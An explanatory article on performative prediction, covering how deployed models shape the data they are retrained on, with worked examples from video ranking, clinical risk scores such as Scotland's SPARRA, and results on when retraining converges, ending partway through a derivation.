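# Training on one's own consequences: feedback loops between policy, data and model

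## What the loop between policy, data and model is

Organisations use predictions about people to decide how to treat them. A lender predicts who will repay and sets interest rates accordingly. A video site predicts what a visitor will watch and puts it at the top of the page. These decisions change what people do next, the organisation records what they did, and its engineers build the next predictor from those records. This creates a feedback loop, in which each new predictor depends on data that earlier versions helped to produce. Economists and sociologists have discussed forecasts that change what they predict for about a century. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem much later and called it *performative prediction*, meaning prediction where deploying a model changes the data used to evaluate it.

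The *model* is the fitted predictor. The *policy* is the rule that turns information or predictions into actions, whether a program or people apply it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the model gives each person a score and the policy is to act whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold changes the policy but not the model. The *data* are the recorded features of each case and its outcome, and *retraining* means fitting the model again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. An *intervention* is an action that sets or changes something in the world rather than only observing it.

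### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical video platform ranks clips by predicted watch time. Two of its clips, one on cooking and one on gardening, are equally appealing. Viewers watch either clip for an average of 5 minutes when it is in the top slot, but only 3 minutes when it is lower on the page, because people tend to choose what they see first.

The platform starts with a nearly random ordering, which by chance puts the cooking clip on top in 55 percent of its showings and the gardening clip in 50 percent. Averaged over both slots, the log shows 4.1 minutes for cooking and 4.0 for gardening. Engineers fit a model to this log without including the slot as an input. The policy sorts by the model's predictions, so cooking now always goes on top and gardening below. Viewers respond to this ordering, and the new log shows 5 minutes for cooking and 3 for gardening. The engineers retrain overnight,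 and the new model predicts 5 and 3. The gap has grown from 0.1 minutes to 2, although viewers' tastes have not changed.

The engineers lacked an *intervention record*, a stored account of which slot each clip got, for which viewer, under which version of the policy and with what probability. That probability is the *propensity* of the action.

### Observing and intervening

Write Y for the minutes watched, X for the features of viewer and clip, and a for the slot. Two averages are easy to confuse:

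- E[Y|X] is the average watch time among cases with features X, under whatever policy was running when the platform collected the data. It answers the question "how long do people like this watch clips like this, as things stand?"
- E[Y|X, do(a)] is the average watch time if the platform itself puts the clip in slot a. It answers the question "how long would they watch if we placed it there?"

The do(a) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. If the policy chooses slots using X and nothing else that bears on watching, a simple sum connects the two averages:

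E[Y|X] = Σₐ π(a|X) · E[Y|X, do(a)]

Here π(a|X) is the propensity. For the cooking clip, the first log gives 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 3 = 4.1, and the second gives 1 × 5 + 0 × 3 = 5. The values 5 and 3 are the same in both logs. Only the propensities changed, and the platform sets them. An engineer who reads the rise from 4.1 to 5 as growing interest in cooking is therefore mistaken, because the rise comes entirely from the change in π.

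Even when the log records the slot, estimates of the slot's effect on watch time can still be misleading. Suppose editors push a clip to the top whenever its subject is in the news. Viewers on those days would have watched for longer in any slot, so the average watch time in the top slot might be 7 minutes, although placing the clip there on an ordinary day yields 5. This is *confounding*, a misleading association between an action and an outcome that arises because something else (here the news) influences both.

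### Self-reinforcing and self-defeating feedback

A prediction can be self-reinforcing, meaning that it prompts an action that makes it come true. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives the example of a platform that displays a video prominently because it expects a click, and the prominent display makes the click more likely. The survey also describes the opposite case, in which a traffic service predicts light traffic on a route and drivers switch to that route and fill it, making the forecast wrong.

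The direction of the feedback depends on how people respond to what they expect of one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam behave as hermits, and depositors in a bank run behave as trackers. Self-reinforcing feedback does not always grow without limit. For example, the cooking clip stops at 5 minutes because there is no slot above the top one.

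People worried about such forecasts long before machine learning. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative, widely known forecast and so change the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable of a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. He mentioned the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote. Two 1954 papers showed how a published forecast could still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, worked on prices, while Herbert Simon worked on election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both treated the outcome as a function of the published forecast, y = R(ŷ). If forecast and outcome both lie between 0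 and 1 and R has no jumps, its graph must meet the diagonal where y equals ŷ, and a forecast at that point comes true. Suppose the fraction of a road's capacity in use is 0.9 minus 0.8 times the forecast fraction. A forecast of 20 percent then leads to a road 74 percent full, but a forecast of 50 percent leads to one exactly 50 percent full.

That proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would need to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), other critics doubted that social reactions are ever as smooth as the proof requires.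 For example, if every driver takes the road when the forecast is below 50 percent and no driver takes it when the forecast is 50 percent or higher, no forecast is correct.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes the smoothness condition by letting the forecaster randomise. On the all-or-nothing road, if the forecaster tosses a coin between forecasts of 49.9 and 50 percent, the road is full half the time, so the average forecast almost matches the average load. Perdomo's procedure uses only observed outcomes to find forecasts that pass every test of this kind in a chosen collection, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. He doubts that such forecasts are worth having.

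### Two separate faults

A system can shape its own data. Separately, whoever fits the next model can fail to account for interventions that shaped the data. Shaping the data is not necessarily a fault, since hospitals predict illness in order to prevent it, but it breaks the usual assumption that the model cannot affect the source of its data.

Shaping can occur without the failure to account for it. Had the engineers stored the slots in the first log, they could have compared the two clips within the top slot, found 5 minutes for each, and left the ranking alone. The platform would still have influenced every number in the log. (The second log would have served them worse even with slots recorded, because it contains no gardening clip on top to compare.)

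The failure can also occur when the system has not shaped its own data. A new platform might buy the first platform's log, without the record of which slot each clip appeared in, and fit a model to it. That model would attribute the effect of placement to viewers' taste, although the new platform had never shown anyone a clip. For some subjects, the missing record is harmless. In Merton's example, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit, so an astronomer can forget every earlier forecast without losing accuracy.

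When both faults occur together, the error produces data that seem to confirm it. Merton's main case was the American trade unionist who wanted to exclude Black workers because he regarded them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left thousands of them out of work, employers facing strikes offered them jobs, and the unionist took the resulting Black strikebreakers as evidence for his view. To show that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton pointed to industries where unions had admitted Black workers and Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared. This compares outcomes under two policies, but only loosely, because the industries that opened their unions may have differed in other ways. *Naive updating*, which means fitting a new model to recent data while ignoring the actions the old model prompted, repeats the unionist's mistake.

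Accurate forecasts can still influence the outcomes they predict. If an event happens with exactly the probability someone announces, any announcement is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the event follows announcements of 50 percent half the time and announcements of 90 percent nine times in ten. Perdomo notes that an observer who sees only forecasts and matching outcomes could conclude that the forecaster is very good and has no influence.

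### Drift, overfitting and gaming

*Drift* is change in the data that would have happened without the system. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast the ageing of a hospital's population, which is drift, with the effect of a triage model that alters when patients arrive. Usage varies, and they follow a common practice of using "concept drift" for both kinds of change and "performative drift" for the kind a model causes. On the video platform, drift includes extra cooking views before a public holiday but not extra views from the top slot. Telling the two apart requires a log that records slots.

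Overfitting means that a model has matched chance patterns in its training sample and so does badly on new cases from the same source. Engineers catch it by setting some data aside and testing the model on it. That test doesn't detect the loop, because any showings set aside from the second log have the same placements as the rest, so predictions of 5 and 3 minutes pass.

Gaming requires someone who understands the rule and wants a particular result from it, such as a film-maker who pads clips because the platform rewards watch time. The viewers who let the cooking clip run had no such aim. Gaming can still be part of a loop. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call such loops "adversarial" and distinguish college applicants who become better prepared from those who only raise their test scores.

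### Five kinds of loop

Pagan and colleagues follow a decision from the person it concerns to that person's recorded features and outcome, then to the model, and then to the next decision. They ask which of these parts the decision changes. The video cases in the table are illustrations.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Case on a video platform | Does it involve retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
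| Sampling | Who is there for later decisions | Viewers who find nothing they like leave | Not necessarily |
| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | Repeated recommendations alter a viewer's interests | Not necessarily |
| Feature | The recorded features of the person | Recommended clips fill the viewing history that the model uses | Not necessarily |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or validation data | Only recommended clips produce a watch time | Yes |
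| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | The top slot lengthens viewing | It closes only when someone reuses the outcome, for example in retraining |

The cooking and gardening clips are an example of the outcome loop. Fairness researchers had paid this loop little attention. Pagan and colleagues classified 24 papers and put only one under that heading. Fybish and Susnjak describe the individual loop as running through later training, which is narrower than the original definition. A recommendation that changes a viewer's interests affects the next recommendation even if the model stays fixed.

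To compare the loops, Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item, which the platform recommended whenever the predicted chance of a click exceeded one half. In the sampling run, users who got no recommendation left, and each new user was more likely to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature run, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, but the loop removed the error. In the outcome run, a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20 percent, and its absence lowered it by as much. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions settled about 0.2 above the true interest of the more interested group and about 0.2 below that of the other, because the model had learned to predict clicks, which no longer measured interest. These figures depend on the rules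 the researchers chose. The simulated platform also retrained after every round in all five runs, so the figures do not show how much retraining contributes.

Several loops can run at once. In lending, a decision can affect a borrower's real ability to repay, their credit score, whether they repay, the lender's training data and the pool of future applicants. Some loops are hard to tell apart from records alone. For example, one would expect a viewing history full of cooking clips both from a viewer who has come to love cooking and from one who was offered little else.

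## When a system takes its own effects for trends in the world

Health services use risk scores to decide which patients to help before they fall ill. If the help works, fewer of those patients fall ill, and the data for the next score show less illness than they would have without the help. An analyst who does not know about the help will mistake its effect for a change in the patients themselves.

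Suppose that 40 percent of patients with a certain blood marker need an emergency admission within a year, and that follow-up care, such as regular calls from a nurse, cuts that to 15 percent. A clinic gives this care to anyone whose predicted risk of admission exceeds 30 percent. At the end of each year, its analysts refit the risk model on that year's data alone, with the marker as an input but no record of who received care.

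| Year | Score in use for patients with the marker | Do they get care? | Share admitted | Score fitted at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | No | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 15% | 15% |

The scores alternate for as long as the clinic keeps refitting them. The marker seems to become nearly harmless, then dangerous again, although neither the patients nor the care has changed. In every second year, 25 of every 100 patients with the marker go to hospital when care would have kept them at home. Each score still accurately describes the year it came from.

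Pooling all the years doesn't help if the care column is still missing. After year 1 the pooled average is 27.5 percent, so the clinic withdraws care, admissions rise, and the average climbs back over 30. It ends up hovering around that cut-off, which means patients get care in about 40 percent of years (0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 40 = 30), less often than under yearly refitting.

Recording who received care removes the error. The logs for years 0 and 1 then show admission rates of 40 percent without care and 15 percent with it. The clinic uses the rate without care to decide who should get care, and that rate stays at 40 percent, so the care continues. The analysts still need the log for year 0, because every patient with the marker received care in year 1, and that year's log alone can't be used to estimate their risk without care, even with care recorded.

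### Scores that predict their own effect

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out the general case. Let Y be 1 if a patient has an emergency admission and 0 otherwise, and let ρ₀ be a first score, fitted before anyone has acted on a score. It estimates

ρ₀(X) ≈ E[Y|X]

Doctors then see ρ₀ and respond to it. A second score, fitted to the data from that period, estimates something else:

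ρ₁(X) ≈ E[Y|X, do(ρ₀(X))]

Here do(ρ₀(X)) means computing the first score and giving it to people who can act on it. Once every patient gets a score, nobody can observe what a patient's risk would be without one.

The paper divides time into epochs, each with one score in use. At the start of an epoch, the health service records each patient's features and computes the score. Doctors then change some of the features they can, such as medicines or blood pressure, but not fixed ones such as age, and the outcome follows. The next score links the features from before the doctors acted to the outcome from after they acted. Suppose a score shows that a drug raises the risk of admission, and doctors take patients off it. The records from the start of the epoch still list the drug, but few of those patients are admitted during the epoch, so the next score underestimates the drug's danger.

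For patients with given features, each score then depends only on the one before it:

ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁)

The subscript e is the epoch number, and h(z) is the risk that remains after doctors respond to a score of z. Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score leads to more intervention, that more intervention lowers the risk, and that both effects are smooth. The curve of h therefore falls without jumps and crosses the diagonal exactly once, at the fixed point z₀, where the score equals the risk that remains after doctors act on it.

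Whether the scores ever reach z₀ depends on how strongly doctors' responses change the risk. According to the paper's first theorem, if the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or below, the scores never converge unless they start exactly there, and they tend towards a lasting oscillation between two values. There are two values because a high score leads to a low one and the reverse. Applying h twice therefore gives a rising curve, along which every second score moves steadily in one direction until it settles. If the slope instead stays between −1 and 0, and away from −1, across a range that the scores never leave, each swing is smaller than the last and the scores converge. (The theorem is slightly too strong at exactly −1. With u = z − 0.5, the curve h(z) = 0.5 − u + u³ has that slope at its fixed point, and scores still creep towards it.)

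The clinic's strict cut-off falls outside the theorem because h drops from 40 to 15 percent at a single point, jumping over the diagonal, and so has no fixed point. The theorem becomes relevant if doctors use their own cut-offs. If these are spread evenly between 20 and 40 percent, h falls by 25 points over a range of 20, which gives a slope of −1.25, and the scores still alternate between 40 and 15. More disagreement among the doctors damps the oscillation. If their cut-offs are spread evenly between 10 and 50 percent, the slope is about −0.63, and the scores run 40, 21, 33, 26 and so on, settling near 28.5.

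That stable score of 28.5 percent is not a good one, because slightly under half of the doctors give care at that score, although every patient with the marker would benefit. Refitting will keep producing the same number. Liley and colleagues make the same point with an example in which the budget for intervention is fixed and half of the patients are at low risk and half at high risk. The stable scores spread the budget over both groups and leave an average risk of 42.8 percent, compared with 42.3 percent if the whole budget goes to the high-risk half. The difference is small, but it shows that convergence does not guarantee the best use of the budget.

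### When a better method does worse

Naive updating can also make an improved fitting method look worse than the one it replaces. Liley and colleagues simulated two methods. The crude one divides patients into two groups and gives everyone in a group the same score. The better one is a logistic regression, which has exactly the right form for the risk without intervention. When nobody acted on the scores, the crude method missed the true risk by 0.124 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regression missed it by 0.056. In a second run, simulated doctors acted on the crude scores before the regression was fitted to the results, and the regression's error rose to 0.197.

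This happened because the simulated interventions lowered the risk of patients with high scores and let the risk of the others rise. The result was a sudden jump in risk at the border between the two groups, which a smooth regression curve can't follow. A manager who compared 0.124 with 0.197 would keep the crude method. A fairer test would fit both methods to data from the same epoch, so that both face the same interventions.

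Liley and colleagues trace these problems to a single mistake in naive updating, which is to treat the effects of intervention as drift. An old score may no longer match outcomes because the population has drifted, or because doctors have acted on the score. In their simplest example, a high estimated risk of influenza leads to widespread vaccination. The risk then looks low, and a naive analyst concludes that vaccination is no longer necessary.

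The two causes can look very similar in the data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. The likely explanation is drift, since surgical care improved and surgeons became willing to operate on older patients. But the gap between predicted and actual deaths would also have widened if the score had prompted doctors to save the patients it flagged, so an analyst cannot identify the cause from that gap alone.

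Naive updating is safe if nobody acts on the score. For example, if a surgeon used EuroSCORE's successor only to tell patients their chances, refitting it on recent operations would bring it up to date without harm.

### What can go missing from the record

The clinic's analysts had no record of the action. Logs also often omit the reason for an action. Suppose that half of the patients with the marker are frail, with a 60 percent risk of admission without care and 22.5 percent with it. The other half are sturdier, with a 20 percent risk without care and 7.5 percent with it. The average risks are still 40 and 15 percent. Doctors can see who is frail and give care only to those patients, but the log does not record why. In the log, 22.5 percent of the patients with care went to hospital, against 20 percent of those without. Care appears to be slightly harmful, although it has cut the frail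 patients' risk by more than half.

This is confounding by frailty. If the log noted that the doctor judged the patient frail, analysts would have a warning against comparing the two groups. They still couldn't compare frail patients with and without care, because the log contains no frail patients who went without it.

The data from before deployment could supply it, if they record who was frail, and those data are the third thing that a health service can lose. A team may discard old records, or leave them out because recent data seem more relevant. The recursion in the 2021 paper assumes that each score is fitted only to the latest epoch. Keeping the old data helps for a time, but ten years later the risk without care may have drifted from 60 percent. To find out, analysts would need a hold-out group of patients for whom nobody had used the score.

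### Asthma as protection against pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers compared several methods of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, they really did die less often than other patients, and a model whose data included their asthma but not their treatment associated asthma with survival.

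A neural network was the most accurate method in the comparison, but the researchers thought it too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. The rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, so the network probably had too. Removing that one known error would not have been enough, because nobody could read the network to check what else it had learned. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes how a newer, more readable type of model later revealed that chest pain and heart disease also falsely appeared to protect patients.

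The asthma pattern came from the way doctors already worked, not from a deployed model. Deploying the network would have created a feedback loop. If a hospital had used it to decide whom to admit, the hospital might have sent asthma patients home, and more of them would have died. A model refitted to those deaths would have rated asthma as dangerous, and the hospital would have admitted asthma patients again. The policy would have alternated as the clinic's did, but starting from year 1 of the table instead of year 0.

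Recording the treatment would not have solved the whole problem, because part of the asthma patients' advantage came from seeking help early, and a hospital may never learn how long a patient waited before coming in. It also could not ethically withhold treatment from these patients to measure their untreated risk.

### SPARRA, a national score

Scotland has faced the updating problem nationwide. SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission) predicts whether a person will have an emergency admission in the next 12 months. The health service has used it since 2006. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13, and the national agency, now called Public Health Scotland, has calculated scores every month for about 80 percent of residents. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and offer help to those at high risk. The agency never refitted version 3.

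Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, describe the score's successor, version 4, which they developed on health records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. In about 9 percent of the 12.8 million cases (a case being one person at one date), the person had an emergency admission or died within the year. Version 4 was more accurate than the old version. Of the 50,000 people each version placed at highest risk, about 4,000 more were later admitted in version 4's group than in the old version's. Keeping an old score can therefore mean missing more people who will be admitted, so a health service cannot escape the problem by refusing to update.

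GPs could see version 3 scores throughout the years that supplied the training data for version 4. If version 3 gave high scores to people with some risk factor, and their GPs responded with closer follow-up, that factor would look less dangerous in the new data. If version 4 then replaced version 3, it would underestimate those people's risk and could divert care away from them. In the notation above, version 3 estimates E[Y|X], and version 4 estimates E[Y|X, do(version 3)]. The expression for version 3 is approximate, because earlier versions had already covered up to 30 percent of the population when the agency fitted it.

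Nobody knows how large the effect is. Version 3 was available all over Scotland, so Liley and colleagues had no comparison group of patients for whom it was unavailable. If GPs rarely acted on the scores, the contamination would be slight.

In one of the paper's tests, the researchers trained a model on data up to May 2014 and found that it predicted admissions about equally well at five later dates, up to May 2017. This is good evidence that drift was slow. But version 3 stayed in use the whole time, so its influence was the same in training and testing, and the test could not detect an error that would appear only when GPs stopped seeing version 3.

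The researchers would ideally have GPs act on version 3's score first, then check version 4 and act on whatever risk remained. In that order, version 4 would be used under the same conditions as in its training data. They considered this impractical and proposed giving GPs only the higher of the two scores. In the clinic example, GPs would see the old score of 40 percent instead of the new score of 15 percent, and patients would keep their care.

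They describe a mild loss in how well the score ranks patients by risk and in how closely predicted risks match actual admission rates. Part of the mismatch with admission rates is deliberate. If a patient scores 40 percent, gets care and ends up with a 15 percent risk, the test counts an error even though the score served its purpose. A more serious drawback is that taking the higher number can only raise a score. If a risk has really fallen since 2012, say because of a better medicine, version 3 will keep showing the old level. The rule guards against underestimating risk but leads to some wasted effort, which seems reasonable for one update. By a fifth or sixth version, however, GPs would be seeing the highest of several ageing scores.

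It is unclear whether GPs are using version 4 yet. The 2024 paper says Public Health Scotland will deploy it nationwide, calculating new scores each month without refitting the model. HDR UK, a health-data institute that funded the work, describes the model as "on its way to being deployed", and the University of Edinburgh says Public Health Scotland will start promoting it to health professionals. *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, the Vallejos Group's project page, says version 4 will soon be deployed, "replacing SPARRAv3". None of these last three sources mentions the plan to show the higher score. If version 4 simply replaces version 3, Scotland will be doing what the 2024 paper warned against.

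### Several models in one hospital

A hospital may run many models at once, and the effects of one can reach the training data of another. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this in 2023. According to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023), they used 130,000 critical care admissions from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They examined three situations:

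- A hospital retrains a model after using it.
- A hospital builds a new model after another model has already been in use.
- A hospital uses two models at the same time.

They found that deploying models can undermine the assumptions behind them and make them perform worse. The clinic is in the first situation. In the second, the team building the new model may never have deployed anything. Suppose the clinic's follow-up care also prevents falls, and another department uses the same patients' records to build a model that predicts falls. That model will underestimate the risk for patients with the marker, because of an admission score its builders may not know exists. Recording only the actions prompted by their own model would not protect the builders from this error.

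The third situation can arise even when neither model's training data had any faults. Each model was fitted to data from a hospital that was not using the other, and each then changes the outcomes the other is supposed to predict.

The simulation shows what could happen to real patient records under assumed responses to the models. It does not measure the actual damage at hospitals, which would depend on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the resulting treatment works. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking which people a model's predictions have affected.

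### Harmful models that stay accurate

In the cases so far, a high predicted risk led to help that lowered the risk. Doctors sometimes instead reserve a treatment for patients who are likely to do well, because it is scarce or has harsh side effects, and the feedback is then self-reinforcing. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

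van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical case. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and decides to treat only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre now withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped most.

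An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 percent of those with slow tumours and 40 percent of those with fast tumours survive for six months. Without it, only 20 percent of those with fast tumours survive that long. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.60 when both groups receive radiotherapy. It rises to 0.71 when patients with fast tumours no longer receive it, even though 20 more of every 100 of them die within six months.

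Retraining would not expose the mistake, because a refitted model would predict 20 percent survival for fast tumours, the centre would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20 percent would survive. The recursion behaves differently here because a higher score now leads to a better outcome, so h is increasing and can cross the diagonal more than once. Suppose the centre treats anyone whose predicted survival exceeds 30 percent. If the first prediction for fast tumours is an accurate 40 percent, these patients continue to be treated and 40 percent survive. If it is wrongly 20 percent, they go untreated and 20 percent survive, which makes the prediction correct from then on.

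Conversely, a good model can lose accuracy because it works. Suppose the clinic has equal numbers of patients with and without the marker. Before anyone gets care, 40 percent of those with the marker and 10 percent of those without it are admitted, so the marker predicts admission fairly well, with an AUC of 0.70. Care then lowers the admission rate among patients with the marker to 15 percent, and the AUC drops to 0.56. Total admissions have halved, but a manager who saw only the AUC might withdraw the score.

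To interpret a change in AUC, one therefore has to know what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations for a simple setting:

| Whom doctors treat under the new policy | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
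| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case is in the first row and the clinic is in the last. In every row, the new policy changes treatment for only one of the two groups, so any change in AUC must come from that group. For instance, if doctors used to treat everyone, the only patients whose outcomes can change are those they no longer treat.

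This reasoning needs strong assumptions: there is a single feature with two values, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In most hospitals, doctors will have treated some patients and not others, and then both groups could change at once. Beyond the proofs, the evidence comes from simulations, where harmful policies raised the AUC, in some cases by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects.

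A second result concerns calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on data from before deployment and remains calibrated afterwards, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect. Such a model has been useless for deciding whom to treat. The clinic's score is miscalibrated after deployment for a good reason, since it predicts that 40 percent will be admitted and the care reduces this to 15 percent. The result is compatible with Perdomo's point that a perfectly calibrated forecast can still influence the outcome, because his forecaster has to match outcomes only once the forecast is public, whereas the model here must also match them before it is used.

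American and European regulators have proposed monitoring medical models after approval, but their guidance concentrates on predictive performance. Such monitoring would fail to flag the radiotherapy model and might wrongly flag the clinic's score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to a random selection of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They recommend the table only for working out afterwards whether a model deployed without such a trial did harm.

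## Where repeated retraining ends up

The clinic's scores alternated without end, while the radiotherapy centre's model settled on a prediction that was accurate and harmful. Whether retraining settles, and on what, depends on how strongly the model moves the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, founded the field by working this out for models in general. (Two of the four authors later gave their survey the same main title.)

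### Stable models and optimal models

The 2020 paper describes the loop with a *distribution map*, D. If θ stands for the numbers that define a model, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once the organisation puts that model to use. The map covers both the policy and people's reactions to it. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. The average loss of a model on the data it brings about is its *performative risk*:

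PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

The model appears in this formula twice because it both makes the predictions and shapes the data. This leads to two notions of a good model. A model is *performatively stable* if it minimizes loss on the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

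An invented school makes one forecast of its pupils' chance of graduating and sets the level of its classes accordingly. The share who graduate is 10 percent plus 0.8 times the forecast. If the school starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains every year, its forecasts rise to 10, 18, 24 percent and so on, and settle at 50 percent, where forecast and outcome agree. That forecast is stable because no other forecast has a lower average squared error on the data that result from using it. Its error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a forecast of 0 on the same data.

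But if the school used a forecast of 0, only 10 percent would graduate, and the average squared error would be 0.1. A forecast of 100 percent would also have an error of 0.1, because 90 percent would then graduate, and these two forecasts are optimal. The performative risk is 0.1 + 0.6θ(1 − θ), which is highest at 50 percent, so retraining has led the school to the least accurate forecast it could have used. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite earlier work, including Perdomo's, with other cases in which stable solutions have the highest performative risk.

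Most research has nevertheless focused on stable models, partly because they are easier to find and to recognise. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a team can check stability with only one deployed model, by retraining it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. To check optimality, the team must know how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce, so the school would have to try out extreme forecasts on real pupils.

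### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem of the 2020 paper uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε units, where the distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance one must move the cases to turn one set into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a case or the model changes by one unit.
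- The strong convexity γ describes how sharply the loss curves. Plotted against θ, the loss forms a bowl whose slope rises by at least γ per unit.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

If two models are a distance r apart, deploying them produces data at most εr apart. The slopes of the average losses on the two sets of data then differ by at most βεr. Each loss's slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, so the minima of the two losses, which are the next two models, are at most (εβ/γ)r apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of deployment and retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining leaves the stable model where it is, and any other model therefore converges to it.

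When the model is a single number and the loss is squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The school's ε is 0.8, and the gap between its forecast and 50 percent shrinks by a fifth each year. The 2020 paper also proves that the stable model has nearly minimal performative risk when the model's influence is weak, but an influence of 0.8 is too strong for that guarantee to help the school.

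The theorem also gives a way to find the correct public forecast, which the 1954 proof did not. Suppose a forecaster for the road whose load falls as the forecast rises starts at 20 percent and then always announces the last observed load. The next forecasts will be 74, 31, 65 and 38 percent, and they will gradually approach 50. The forecaster doesn't need to know how drivers respond.

The theorem doesn't cover cut-offs, because near a cut-off a tiny change in the model can produce a large change in the data. In an example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, much as it did with the clinic's strict cut-off, and no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo consider this a serious limitation, since people in medicine and education often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Even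 when responses are smooth, a stable model can be hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is well above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have solutions, but nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly.

### The stable signal

On many platforms, the model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining can still end up somewhere useful, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. He calls this part the *stable signal*, and his example is the quality of a video. If the deployed model predicts h(X), he assumes that the average outcome is

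E[Y|X] = a · signal(X) + b · h(X)

Here a is the strength of the signal, and b, the *feedback coefficient*, is how much the average outcome moves when the deployed prediction moves by one unit.

Engineers then choose new predictions f that minimise the average of (f − Y)² + d·f². The number d is a penalty on large predictions, and d = 0 gives ordinary least squares. For cases with an average outcome of m, the derivative is 2(f − m) + 2df, and setting it to zero gives f = m/(1 + d). Substituting the assumed outcome for m gives the recursion:

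next = (a · signal + b · current) / (1 + d)

At a fixed point, next equals current, which gives

fixed point = a · signal / (1 + d − b)

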